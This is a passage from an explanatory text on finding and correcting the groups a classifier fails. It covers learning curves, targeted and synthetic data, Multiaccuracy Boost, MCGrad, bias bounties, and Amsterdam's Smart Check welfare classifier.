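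Chen and colleagues used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients to predict deaths in hospital. A group's size did not determine how well the classifier did. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they were only about 3% of the total and white patients were 71%. The researchers then sorted the notes by topic and found that, among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". Training on larger samples suggested that more cancer cases would not reduce these errors, so they recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories instead.

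Adding examples worked best for book reviews, where the task was to predict a star rating from the text. Of the 13,244 reviews, 18% were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The researchers kept 1,939 reviews of books by men in the training data and gradually added reviews of books by women until the numbers were equal. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men, but the experiment left out most of the available reviews of books by men, so it doesn't show what would happen with all of them included.

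In preliminary tests, training a separate classifier for each group instead of collecting more data raised the error rates of both groups, because each classifier had fewer cases to learn from.

### Predicting the gain before paying for it

A learning curve shows how the error rate falls as the training data grow. Chen and colleagues fit one for each group, in the form

*e*ᵍ = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*

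where *n* is the number of group members in the training data. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, and *β* sets how fast. The floor, *δ*, is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. It combines noise with any bias that more data can't remove.

Suppose the city's training data contain 400 members of the hidden group. The city trains the classifier with 100, 200 and then all 400, and each time measures the error rate on group members kept out of training. The table shows two possible results, with the fitted curves extended beyond 400 members.

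| Group members in training data | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 32% |
| 200 | 36% | 31% |
| 400 (now) | 30% | 30% |
| 800 (predicted) | 26% | 29% |
| 1,600 (predicted) | 22.5% | 29% |
| Unlimited (predicted) | 15% | 28% |

The error rate today is the same in both columns, but collecting more cases makes sense only if the curve is steep. Even then, the returns diminish. The next 400 cases lower the error rate by about four points, and the 800 after that by about three. Since the group makes up 2% of applicants, the city would have to wait for 60,000 applications to find all 1,200 cases.

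These predictions are rough. With 200 group members to test on, an error rate of 30% has a margin of about six points either way, which is as large as the difference between two rows of the table. Averaging over repeated runs with different random subsets helps somewhat, and Chen and colleagues used 50 repetitions. The floor is the hardest part to estimate because it lies furthest from the data. A city could therefore buy the new cases in batches and refit the curve after each one.

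### When more of the same group doesn't help

A learning curve requires retraining the classifier many times. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a quicker way to tell whether a group needs its own data. They took classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits and trained them further on a fixed number of cases, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%.

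Some groups' share of the additional training data made no difference. The chest X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whether they made up all of that data or none. But the skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the additional data included none. Neither a group's rarity, the classifier's initial performance on it, nor an imbalance in its true labels reliably predicted whether it would benefit.

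The best predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the classifier's embedding, comparing only cases with the same true label. Take a classifier that sorts digits into odd and even. Red and green digits get similar embeddings, so what the classifier learns from red ones also works on green ones. Digits below five and above five get different embeddings, and practice on one set helps much less with the other. Alloula and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that changing the groups' shares can affect a group's accuracy only within this limit:

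change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy

Here *ε* is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of falling in any one region of the embedding space. The limit is loose, since *ε* was 0.17 for low and high digits, which allows a change of 34 points. In practice the method relies on the observed correlation between distance and benefit, which was between 0.60 and 0.95 for two large radiology models. Balancing their training data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by the type or angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by two or three points.

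This check needs only embeddings of cases the organisation already has. However, it tends to overstate the distance for small groups, which the loop is most likely to find. Alloula and colleagues also kept the total amount of data fixed, whereas the loop adds to it.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added as many as 1,000 from another. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of additional hospital.

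| Additional hospital | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Choosing a hospital did not reliably help the failing group, whether the choice was based on the number of patients from that group, their proportion, or how similar the hospital's patients were.

The gain did correlate with whether the new data brought the classifier's average output for the group closer to the group's true rate. If a classifier predicts death for 20% of a group's patients and only 12% die, it must be wrong about at least 8% of them. An organisation can use this measure to choose between datasets it already holds, but not to decide which data to collect, because it has to retrain the classifier with each dataset to see how the average changes.

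Some of this volatility is probably chance, because the table shows the most extreme results from a dozen hospitals and many of the groups were tiny. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions lowered accuracy on Black patients by 4.2 points. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one patient. The result is still a reason not to assume that any additional data will help.

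### Choosing cases for a known weakness

When unlabelled cases are plentiful, developers can choose which ones to label and add. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 20 broad classes. In each class they removed three quarters of the training images of one subclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals.

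They then took a separate set of labelled images and, for each broad class, trained a simple linear model to distinguish the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The linear model used embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, and scored each new image by how much it resembled the errors. They added the 100 highest-scoring images in each class from an unused pool to the training data and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they instead added 100 random images, or the 100 the classifier was least confident about.

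| Images added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Random | 71.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 71.6% |
| Most similar to the errors | 72.0% |

Accuracy on the rare subclasses also rose most when the researchers chose images by similarity to the errors. The overall differences are small, partly because the pool still contained the rare subclasses at their normal frequency. About 20 of every 100 randomly selected images therefore came from the subclass that the training data lacked. A random draw would include few images from a group as rare as the city's hidden one.

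Low confidence is a popular criterion for choosing which data to collect, but a classifier can be confident about kinds of people it has hardly seen. In *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) explain that this can happen when the embedding has lost the traits that distinguish a rare group. They train the classifier to also predict whether each case comes from an underrepresented group. In tests on census data and toxic comments, this led the selection methods to pick more cases from rare groups.

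AdaVision, a program by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, combines the search for a failing group with the collection of data:

1. The user describes a kind of image, such as "stop sign".
2. The program retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion and runs the classifier on them.
3. The user marks some of the outputs as right or wrong.
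4. The program retrieves more images that match the description and resemble the failures, and the user refines the description.
5. A language model suggests further descriptions to try.

Participants in a 40-person study found nearly twice as many failures with these features as with a plain image search. Gao and colleagues then took 30 of the failing groups, such as bananas on kitchen counters, and trained a leading image classifier further on 20 images from each. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of ordinary images of the same objects.

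| Accuracy on | Before | After 600 ordinary images | After 600 targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the failing groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, images from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Groups at risk of new errors | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the original test | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

This is strong evidence that a small, well-chosen set of examples can repair a specific weakness. Ordinary images produced about half of the improvement, though, so an evaluation without that comparison would have overstated the benefit of targeting. Gao and colleagues tested a single round on six kinds of object. They could also search for whatever they needed, which a welfare office cannot do.

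### Synthetic cases

If real examples are scarce, a generative model can produce artificial ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tests this on ten groups of patients defined by sex and age, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one no better than chance. The worst group's score was 0.17 with all the real data alone and 0.31 with 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images. The average rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

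That is a meaningful gain for the worst group, but the group remained far behind the rest. With only 500 real images, adding the same 40,000 synthetic ones made the classifier worse, because there were too few real images to offset the differences between synthetic and real ones. Synthetic data may therefore be least reliable where an organisation has the fewest real cases.

*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) also reports that synthetic ultrasound images of neck arteries improved results for the two age groups underrepresented in the real data, people 44 or younger and people 60 or older.

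Jain and colleagues generated images from descriptions of a classifier's weak spots, such as a white cat on grass. On real photographs that matched the descriptions, training with these images improved accuracy more than training with generic synthetic images did. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

### Checking that the correction hasn't hurt anyone else

A correction can harm other groups in several ways. Giving one group more influence on training leaves less for the others, and data from a new source may not suit every group. The classifier may also learn a new shortcut. Gao and colleagues found that their classifier mistook lemons next to tea for consommé, a clear soup. More pictures of lemons with tea might have taught it to call every bowl of soup a lemon, so they also tested it on consommé. They checked 19 such groups in all.

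Overall accuracy is a poor safeguard. Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to label faces as young or old, on data with few young men and few old women. They then doubled the weight of certain cases in training, a method similar to the reweighting that Amsterdam used.

| Accuracy on | Before | Double weight for both rare groups | Double weight for cases that resemble the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
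| Young men | 56.8% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 87.2% | 90.1% |
| Everyone | 79.5% | 79.7% | 79.6% |

Doubling the weight of both rare groups raised overall accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy for old men by more than three points. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues propose a method for choosing new data that rejects an updated classifier if its accuracy on a validation set falls too far. That rule alone would not have prevented this change.

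A better check is to run the old and new classifiers on the same fresh cases and count, for each group, how many errors the new one fixes and how many it introduces. Suppose that in a group of 300 it fixes 5 and introduces 15, so the error rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. If the change had no real effect on the group's error rate, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time. The same two error rates measured on separate samples of 300 would not differ significantly, so using the same cases makes harm easier to detect.

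The organisation should also read the new errors, because they may be concentrated in a group that nobody has named. Suppose the city's new classifier lowers the hidden group's error rate from 30% to 20% but raises everyone else's from 4.5% to 5%. In 10,000 cases, that removes 20 errors in the hidden group and adds 49 elsewhere. Those 49 might be acceptable if they were spread evenly, but if they all fell on one group of 300 people, that group's error rate would rise by about 16 percentage points.

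### The cost to the people sampled

In many settings, collecting a true label means doing something to a person. To add 1,200 members of the hidden group to its training data, the city would have to investigate 1,200 more of them, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong. Under the audit design described earlier, the city investigates 19% of applicants. If it investigated every member of the hidden group, they would be more than five times as likely to be investigated as the average applicant. The city would also catch more of their mistakes, and might penalise them for mistakes that go unnoticed in others.

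The city could reduce the burden by having experts re-check existing files and by not using the results against the applicants. It could also ask for paid volunteers, but they may differ from the rest of the group, and people who depend on the city for income may not feel free to refuse.

Collecting data on a group also usually means recording who belongs to it, which may be sensitive. Pang and colleagues' method needs group labels only for a small validation set, which it uses to estimate whether training on a new case would make the classifier fairer. Synthetic data protect privacy less than they seem to. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), privacy attacks succeed most where the generative model has overfitted its training examples, which happens disproportionately with underrepresented groups.

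A 2019 Google project shows how badly data collection can treat the people it is meant to help. Google wanted face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work for all skin tones, and it paid people for face scans with $5 gift cards. In October, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors hired through the staffing firm Randstad had been told to target people with darker skin. According to Vice, they approached homeless people in Atlanta, students, and people attending the BET Awards in Los Angeles. Some called the scan a "selfie game" and pressed people to sign the consent form without reading it, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One former contractor said they were told to choose homeless people because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media".

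According to Fortune (2019), Google said it had suspended the project and was investigating Randstad. Google also said it took the claims seriously and aimed to make a fairer product. Atlanta's city attorney wrote to the company demanding answers. Some workers blamed Google managers for the instruction about homeless people, but DiversityInc cites a source who said no Google manager was present when Randstad gave it. According to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019), Google allegedly set daily quotas, which would have given contractors a reason to rush people through the consent form.

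## Repeating the loop: what later rounds find and when to stop

Once an organisation has repaired one failing group, it runs the loop again on the new classifier. Other failing groups should be easier to see with fewer of the first group's errors in the way, but how much easier depends on the size of the first failure. Suppose the city lowers the hidden group's error rate from 30% to 5%, which removes 50 of the classifier's 500 errors. The smaller group from the earlier example, with 20 members and 6 errors, then makes up 1.3% of all errors instead of 1.2%, so a second reader is hardly more likely to notice it. Repairing a failure that affects half the population can make other groups much easier to see.

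### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues call their automated cycle of auditing and correction Multiaccuracy Boost. Its goal is multiaccuracy, which they define using a collection of tests. Each test *c* gives every case *x* a number between −1 and 1. A classifier is multiaccurate if, for every test in the collection,

average over all cases of *c*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*(*x*)) ≤ *α*

Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted probability and *y*(*x*) is the true label (0 or 1), so the bracketed term is the residual. The tolerance *α* is fixed beforehand.

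The simplest test assigns 1 to members of a group and 0 to everyone else, so the average is the group's share of the cases multiplied by its mean residual. The same test with −1 in place of 1 catches predictions that are too low.

The city's hidden group has 15 false positives and 45 false negatives among 200 people. If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the mean residual is (15 − 45)/200 = −0.15, and multiplying by the group's 2% share gives −0.003. With *α* = 0.01, the classifier would pass the test for this group despite misclassifying 30% of its members. If the group had 30 errors of each kind, they would cancel and the classifier would pass at any tolerance.

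The algorithm runs as follows, with a simple learning method, such as a small decision tree, as the auditor:

1. Split the cases into those that the original classifier flags and those that it passes over.
2. Draw a fresh audit sample and train the auditor to predict the residual, once on all cases and once on each of the two parts.
3. For each of the three, average the predicted residual times the actual residual, and pick the largest result.
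4. Stop if that result is no more than *α*.
5. Otherwise correct the predictions and return to step 2.

Splitting the cases reduces the cancelling. All errors among the passed-over cases are false negatives, so the hidden group reaches 0.0045 there instead of 0.003.

The correction works on odds, meaning the probability that a case is positive divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × e^(−*η* × *h*(*x*))

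where *h*(*x*) is the auditor's predicted residual and *η* sets the size of the step. Take a case with a predicted probability of 70%, for which the auditor predicts a residual of 0.5. With *η* = 1, the odds fall from 2.33 to 1.42 and the probability falls to 59%. If the next round produces the same prediction, the probability falls to 46% and the output changes from positive to negative.

The finished system is the original classifier, unchanged, plus a series of corrections, and every new case goes through all of them.

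Kim and colleagues prove that the process must end. With a suitable step size, each correction lowers the average loss by at least *α*²/16. Loss can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most 16 times the initial loss divided by *α*². For an initial loss of 0.2 and *α* = 0.01, that limit is 32,000 rounds, but in their experiments the algorithm stopped after 5 to 50 rounds.

The proof assumes fresh labelled cases in every round, and halving *α* multiplies the number of cases it requires by about 16. When labels are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one sample and adding random noise to the measurements. They warn that a flexible auditor will eventually find patterns that exist only in the sample.

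A classifier that passes this check may still be unreliable in other ways. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes a simulated setting in which this kind of correction doesn't remove a model's overconfidence. If a classifier assigns a 90% probability to cases that are positive 70% of the time, and 10% to an equal number that are positive 30% of the time, the residuals average zero even though the classifier is overconfident on both sets.

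### The face experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the task from Gender Shades. They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs to guess whether a face was male or female, and it was 98.4% accurate on other photographs from that collection. They used 855 of the parliamentary portraits as the audit sample and 415 for the final test. The auditor received no race or skin-colour labels and worked on embeddings from a separate model trained to compress and reconstruct faces.

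The researchers looked at the test images with the largest predicted residuals to see what the auditor had found. In the first round, these were all of women, both black and white, while the images with the smallest predicted residuals were of men in suits. After one correction, the images with the largest predicted residuals were all of dark-skinned women. A handful of pictures per round is weak evidence, but the order makes sense because the classifier failed women in general, and the narrower failure stood out once the first correction had reduced the broader one.

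The algorithm stopped after five rounds. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the last two layers of the classifier on the same 855 images.

| Error rate | Original | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

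The correction removed about two thirds of the errors on dark-skinned women, from roughly 35 to 11 of the 88 in the test. Retraining did better, but with smaller audit samples the correction came closer to it and sometimes outperformed it, because the correction has less to learn from each image.

The choice of embedding also affected the final error rate for dark-skinned women, which was 13.6% with embeddings from one of the classifier's own last two layers and 17.0% with embeddings from the other. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's internal representation can lose the traits an auditor needs.

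In another test, on census data, the researchers removed race and sex and used a decision tree to audit an income classifier for 50 rounds. The error rate fell from 24.9% to 18.3% for white men and from 4.8% to 4.5% for black women. White men were 63% of the sample and had the highest error rate, so they accounted for most of the errors that could be corrected. The algorithm focuses on groups with the most errors, which need not be minorities.

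### Testing the promise to do no harm

Men's error rate on the portraits rose from 0.4% to 1.8%, or from one man to about four, which could be chance. But it also rose in a larger test on 6,880 photographs from another collection, from 0.7% to 3.2%, while the error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%. Because 79% of the people pictured were men, the correction added about 135 errors on men while removing about 170 on women.

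Kim and colleagues report that the total error rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their figures for men and women imply that it fell only to 4.9%. The overall gain was therefore small.

They also prove what they call a "do-no-harm" guarantee. For any group that the auditor checks,

new error rate ≤ 3 × old error rate + 4*α*/*p*

where *p* is the group's share of the cases. They don't report the *α* they used for faces, so the table assumes 0.01.

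| Group | Share of cases | Old error rate | Guaranteed limit | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, parliamentary portraits | 55% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| Men, larger collection | 79% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Dark-skinned men, parliamentary portraits | 25% | 1.0% | 19% | 2.9% |
| A group the size of the city's hidden group | 2% | 4.5% | over 100% | – |

The results are consistent with the guarantee, but much worse results would have been too. For a group that makes up 2% of cases, the guarantee rules nothing out unless *α* is far smaller. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice. They conclude that the method "does not harm the populations that are already classified well", but the error rate for men in the larger collection more than quadrupled, which contradicts this. An organisation that uses the method still needs to compare the old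 and new classifiers group by group after each round.

### Repeated correction in commercial use

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that Meta runs on hundreds of models. It aims for multicalibration, a stricter standard under which predicted probabilities must match real frequencies within every group and at every level of prediction. For example, if a classifier gives some cases an 80% probability of being positive, about 80% of those cases should be positive within each group, such as the young or the old.

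MCGrad trains a set of decision trees to correct the predictions, using the current predictions as one of the inputs. Engineers list features that matter, such as age and country, but don't have to define groups, which Tax and colleagues found many engineers struggled to do. Because correcting one region can spoil another, the method repeats the process on its own output. It sets some labelled cases aside and stops at the last round before the average loss on those cases rises. If the first round makes the loss worse, it makes no correction.

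One round is often too few. On six of 11 public datasets, limiting the method to a single round more than doubled its calibration error for the worst group. On four datasets of 600,000 to 3.2 million records, the method ran for 20 to 35 rounds.

The stopping rule protected most models in use, but not all. The correction lowered the loss for 88.7% of 120 models at Meta. In a later check of 65 models, it did so for 80.3%, but a standard measure of calibration error rose by 26% or more for the worst-affected tenth of models. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as using training and test cases from clearly different populations. A stopping rule is less reliable when the cases it uses differ from those the classifier will meet.

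Correction can also use too many labels. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* compared models on tables, images and text, and found that those well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark results in which ordinary calibration worked better than holding data back for a later correction. Tax and colleagues disagree, since simple calibration did not match MCGrad on their data. This dispute concerns probabilities, and a classifier with accurate probabilities for a group can still misclassify many of its cases.

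### Bias bounties

Software companies pay outsiders for reporting security bugs. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a similar scheme for finding groups that a classifier fails. A participant submits a program that decides whether a case belongs to a group, and a model that they expect to do better on that group than the current classifier.

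Participants must submit both a group and a model that does better on it. If they could submit only a list of errors, they could present unrelated mistakes as a pattern. If they could submit a group without a better model, they might choose one where nobody can improve the predictions, such as blurry photographs.

The organiser runs both programs on held-out data and accepts the submission if

group's share of cases × reduction in its error rate ≥ *ε*

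where *ε* is a threshold set in advance. Suppose somebody finds the city's hidden group and submits a model that lowers its error rate from 30% to 10%. The score is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, which is also the amount by which the overall error rate falls, from 5% to 4.6%.

An accepted submission becomes a new rule at the front of a decision list. If a case belongs to the submitted group, the list uses the new model; otherwise, it uses the old classifier, so nobody has to retrain anything. Every accepted submission lowers the overall error rate by at least *ε*, so if the classifier starts with a 5% error rate, there can be at most 0.05/*ε* accepted submissions, or 25 if *ε* = 0.002. Checking submissions on held-out data instead of with perfect knowledge guarantees only half that improvement, which doubles the limit. An organiser that pays in proportion to the improvement can also cap the total cost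 in advance.

When groups overlap, an update for one can raise the error rate for another. Suppose the city accepts a model for renters and later one for people under 30. Young renters now get the second model, which may suit them less well, so the error rate for renters could rise again. After each update, the system therefore checks whether any earlier version of the list did better on a group it has already accepted. If one did by a large enough margin, the system adds another rule at the front of the list, which sends members of that group back to the earlier version. These repairs count towards the same limit, so they can't go on forever.

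The protection is weak for small groups. A group's error rate can still exceed its best earlier result by as much as *ε* divided by the group's share of cases. With *ε* = 0.002, that is one percentage point for a group that makes up a fifth of the population, but ten points for the city's hidden group.

Groups that nobody has submitted have no protection. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the system on US census data with 11 groups defined by race, sex or age, adding them one at a time. Before they added the group of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, its error rate for income prediction in Oregon rose markedly as they made the updates for young and middle-aged people.

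The order of the updates also mattered. Using data about employment in New York, the researchers applied updates for the same 11 groups in two different orders. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

Repeated submissions also make the held-out data a less reliable test, since participants can adjust their models until one happens to score well on those cases. The proposed system therefore reveals only whether it has accepted a submission. The number of cases needed for a guarantee then grows slowly with the number of submissions, but very fast as *ε* shrinks. For 1,000 submissions, *ε* = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires hundreds of millions of labelled cases. That is a worst-case figure, and a real bounty would probably work with far fewer, but without the guarantee.

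### Two trials with students

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tried the idea in 2022 with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. Each team worked alone on census data. The table shows some of the 15 updates made by one of the most successful teams.

| Update | Group | Share of cases | Group's error rate | Overall error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 27.96% |
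| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% → 17.3% | 22.03% |
| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% → 16.6% | 16.98% |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 5.3% | 4.5% → 4.1% | 16.96% |
| 8 | Real estate brokers and sales agents | 0.8% | 31.5% → 29.1% | 16.81% |
| 15 | Cases chosen by a model trained on the classifier's errors | 0.09% | 56% → 32% | 16.68% |

The first two updates produced 97% of the improvement. They covered men and women, who together are everyone in the data, so they amounted to replacing the whole classifier. The other 13 lowered the overall error rate by 0.3 points. The last update's improvement may not be real, because its percentages are consistent with a group of 25 people whose errors fell from 14 to 8. The trial also ran without the safeguard described above, so teams could see their held-out scores even for rejected submissions.

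Almost all the best teams combined their own ideas about groups with automated searches. Teams that relied on algorithms alone reduced errors less. The researchers report this informally and give no figures for the difference.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 139 students in 45 teams had slightly over a month to improve predictions of income for people in the southern United States. The data covered 485,906 people. All teams could improve one shared model, and each team's submissions also went into a separate model for that team.

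The teams made 6,914 submissions. One team used a brute-force program to send 3,137 of them, which left the other teams' submissions waiting in a long queue, and the researchers excluded that team from most of their analysis. Only 20 updates to the shared model were accepted. They came from 11 teams, and a single team made the first seven.

| | Automated search | Groups chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
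| Share of submissions accepted | 13.6% | 25.8% |
| Updates accepted by the shared model | 3 | 16 |

This supports the earlier finding that people add something to an automated search. But the automated methods were techniques such as clustering, so the result may not apply to language models, which can also draw on general knowledge about jobs and incomes. The students chose their own methods, so differences in skill or effort could explain part of the gap.

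Many teams mistakenly picked groups that earn less because of discrimination, such as women and African Americans. But a model can predict low pay accurately, so it doesn't necessarily fail a disadvantaged group. All 95 submissions that used hearing loss to define a group selected people without it. The students may have misread the census coding, in which 1 means a person has the disability and 2 means they don't.

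The shared model had a mean squared error of 17,010.49 on the test data, about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best team's own model. The trial is therefore weak evidence that pooling everyone's discoveries produces a better model. The shared model's advantage was larger on the training data (15,425 against 16,052), which suggests that many of its extra patterns did not hold for new people. The five best team models also gave many individuals substantially different predictions from the shared model, although the overall errors were nearly identical.

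### When to stop

Multiaccuracy Boost stops when the strongest remaining pattern falls below *α*. MCGrad stops when another round would raise the loss on the cases set aside, and a bounty stops when nobody can submit an acceptable pair. Whichever rule an organisation uses, stopping means only that this auditor finds nothing more with these data and features, so failing groups may remain.

In the face experiment, the algorithm stopped while the classifier still misclassified 12.5% of dark-skinned women and 0.8% of light-skinned men. Some of those errors were avoidable, because retraining on the same 855 images cut the error rate for dark-skinned women to 6.8%.

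If the stopping threshold weights a group by its size, the search can also stop while a small group's error rate could still be reduced substantially. When the best remaining improvement scores just under *ε*, a group's error rate could still fall by nearly *ε* divided by the group's share of cases.

| Threshold *ε* | Group with 20% of cases | Group with 2% | Group with 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 points | 50 points | any amount |
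| 0.002 | 1 point | 10 points | any amount |
| 0.0005 | 0.25 points | 2.5 points | 25 points |

A lower threshold catches smaller groups but also accepts more models that pass by chance. In 10,000 labelled cases, *ε* = 0.002 requires a net gain of 20 correct answers, and *ε* = 0.0005 requires a net gain of five. Suppose a submitted model changes the result for 100 cases, and each change is as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. The model will gain at least 20 about 3% of the time and at least five about 30% of the time. When Globus-Harris and colleagues replayed the 2023 competition with other thresholds, higher ones gave a worse final model and lower ones led to overfitting. They recommend trying several values before a competition starts.

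The supply of fresh audit samples is another limit. If the city divides its 10,000 labelled cases among five rounds, each round has 2,000 cases and about 100 errors. As in the earlier sample, 100 errors are enough to notice the hidden group but not the group a tenth of its size, so five careful rounds could all miss the smaller group.

The city can set its stopping rule before the first round by choosing the smallest group and the smallest gap it wants to find, such as a ten-point gap in a group that makes up 2% of applicants. Each round then needs enough fresh labels to detect a gap of that size. If testing confirms none of the suspected gaps in a round with enough labels, the city has a reason to stop. If it runs out of labels first, it should report that as the reason it stopped.

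Sometimes a group's error rate stays high although many people have tried to lower it. According to the original bounty proposal, this is a sign that the organisation needs better data on the group, either more representative cases or more informative features. More rounds on the same data are then unlikely to help, and the organisation has to reconsider what data to collect. Even a search that has found nothing for several rounds can become out of date. Tax and colleagues warn that their corrections may make predictions worse after the population changes, so a city that alters its application form or starts to receive different applicants has reason to begin again.

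## A city tries the loop on welfare applications

Amsterdam tested, repaired and retested a classifier called Smart Check, which marked welfare applications for investigation. Development began in 2019, when biased algorithms were already causing scandals elsewhere in the Netherlands.

Normally, a caseworker screens each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the screening, open fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It was also meant to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make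 Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

The classifier used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate score for each feature, so staff can see what each one contributed. The classifier flagged any application with a total risk score above 0.56.

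The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

### The first trial

In the first trial, the city ran the classifier silently on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged.

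The classifier was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

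These comparisons depend on what one divides the wrongful flags by. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original classifier.

| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people by everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people by all flagged people | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
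| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people by everyone who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The classifier treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate. The overall error rates work out to 40% for Dutch and 42% for non-Dutch applicants, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between the groups.

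The city chose the false positive share. This follows a flowchart in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). When an intervention is punitive and developers want to protect everyone in the group, the flowchart recommends dividing the group's false positives by its size. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

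The false positive share is also easier to measure, because it requires true labels only for flagged applications. The false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applications were in order, and the label for those was only a caseworker's judgement that no investigation was needed.

However, honest people in two groups can face different chances of a wrongful flag even when the groups have equal false positive shares. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.70%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrongful flag, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant.

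Another question in the flowchart is whether developers trust the labels. Answering "no" leads to counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision would change if a sensitive trait were different. We think "no" would have been the better answer, given what the city had admitted about its labels.

### Reweighting by nationality

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality, by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

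A standard way to set such weights is

weight = group's share of cases × label's share of cases / share of cases with both

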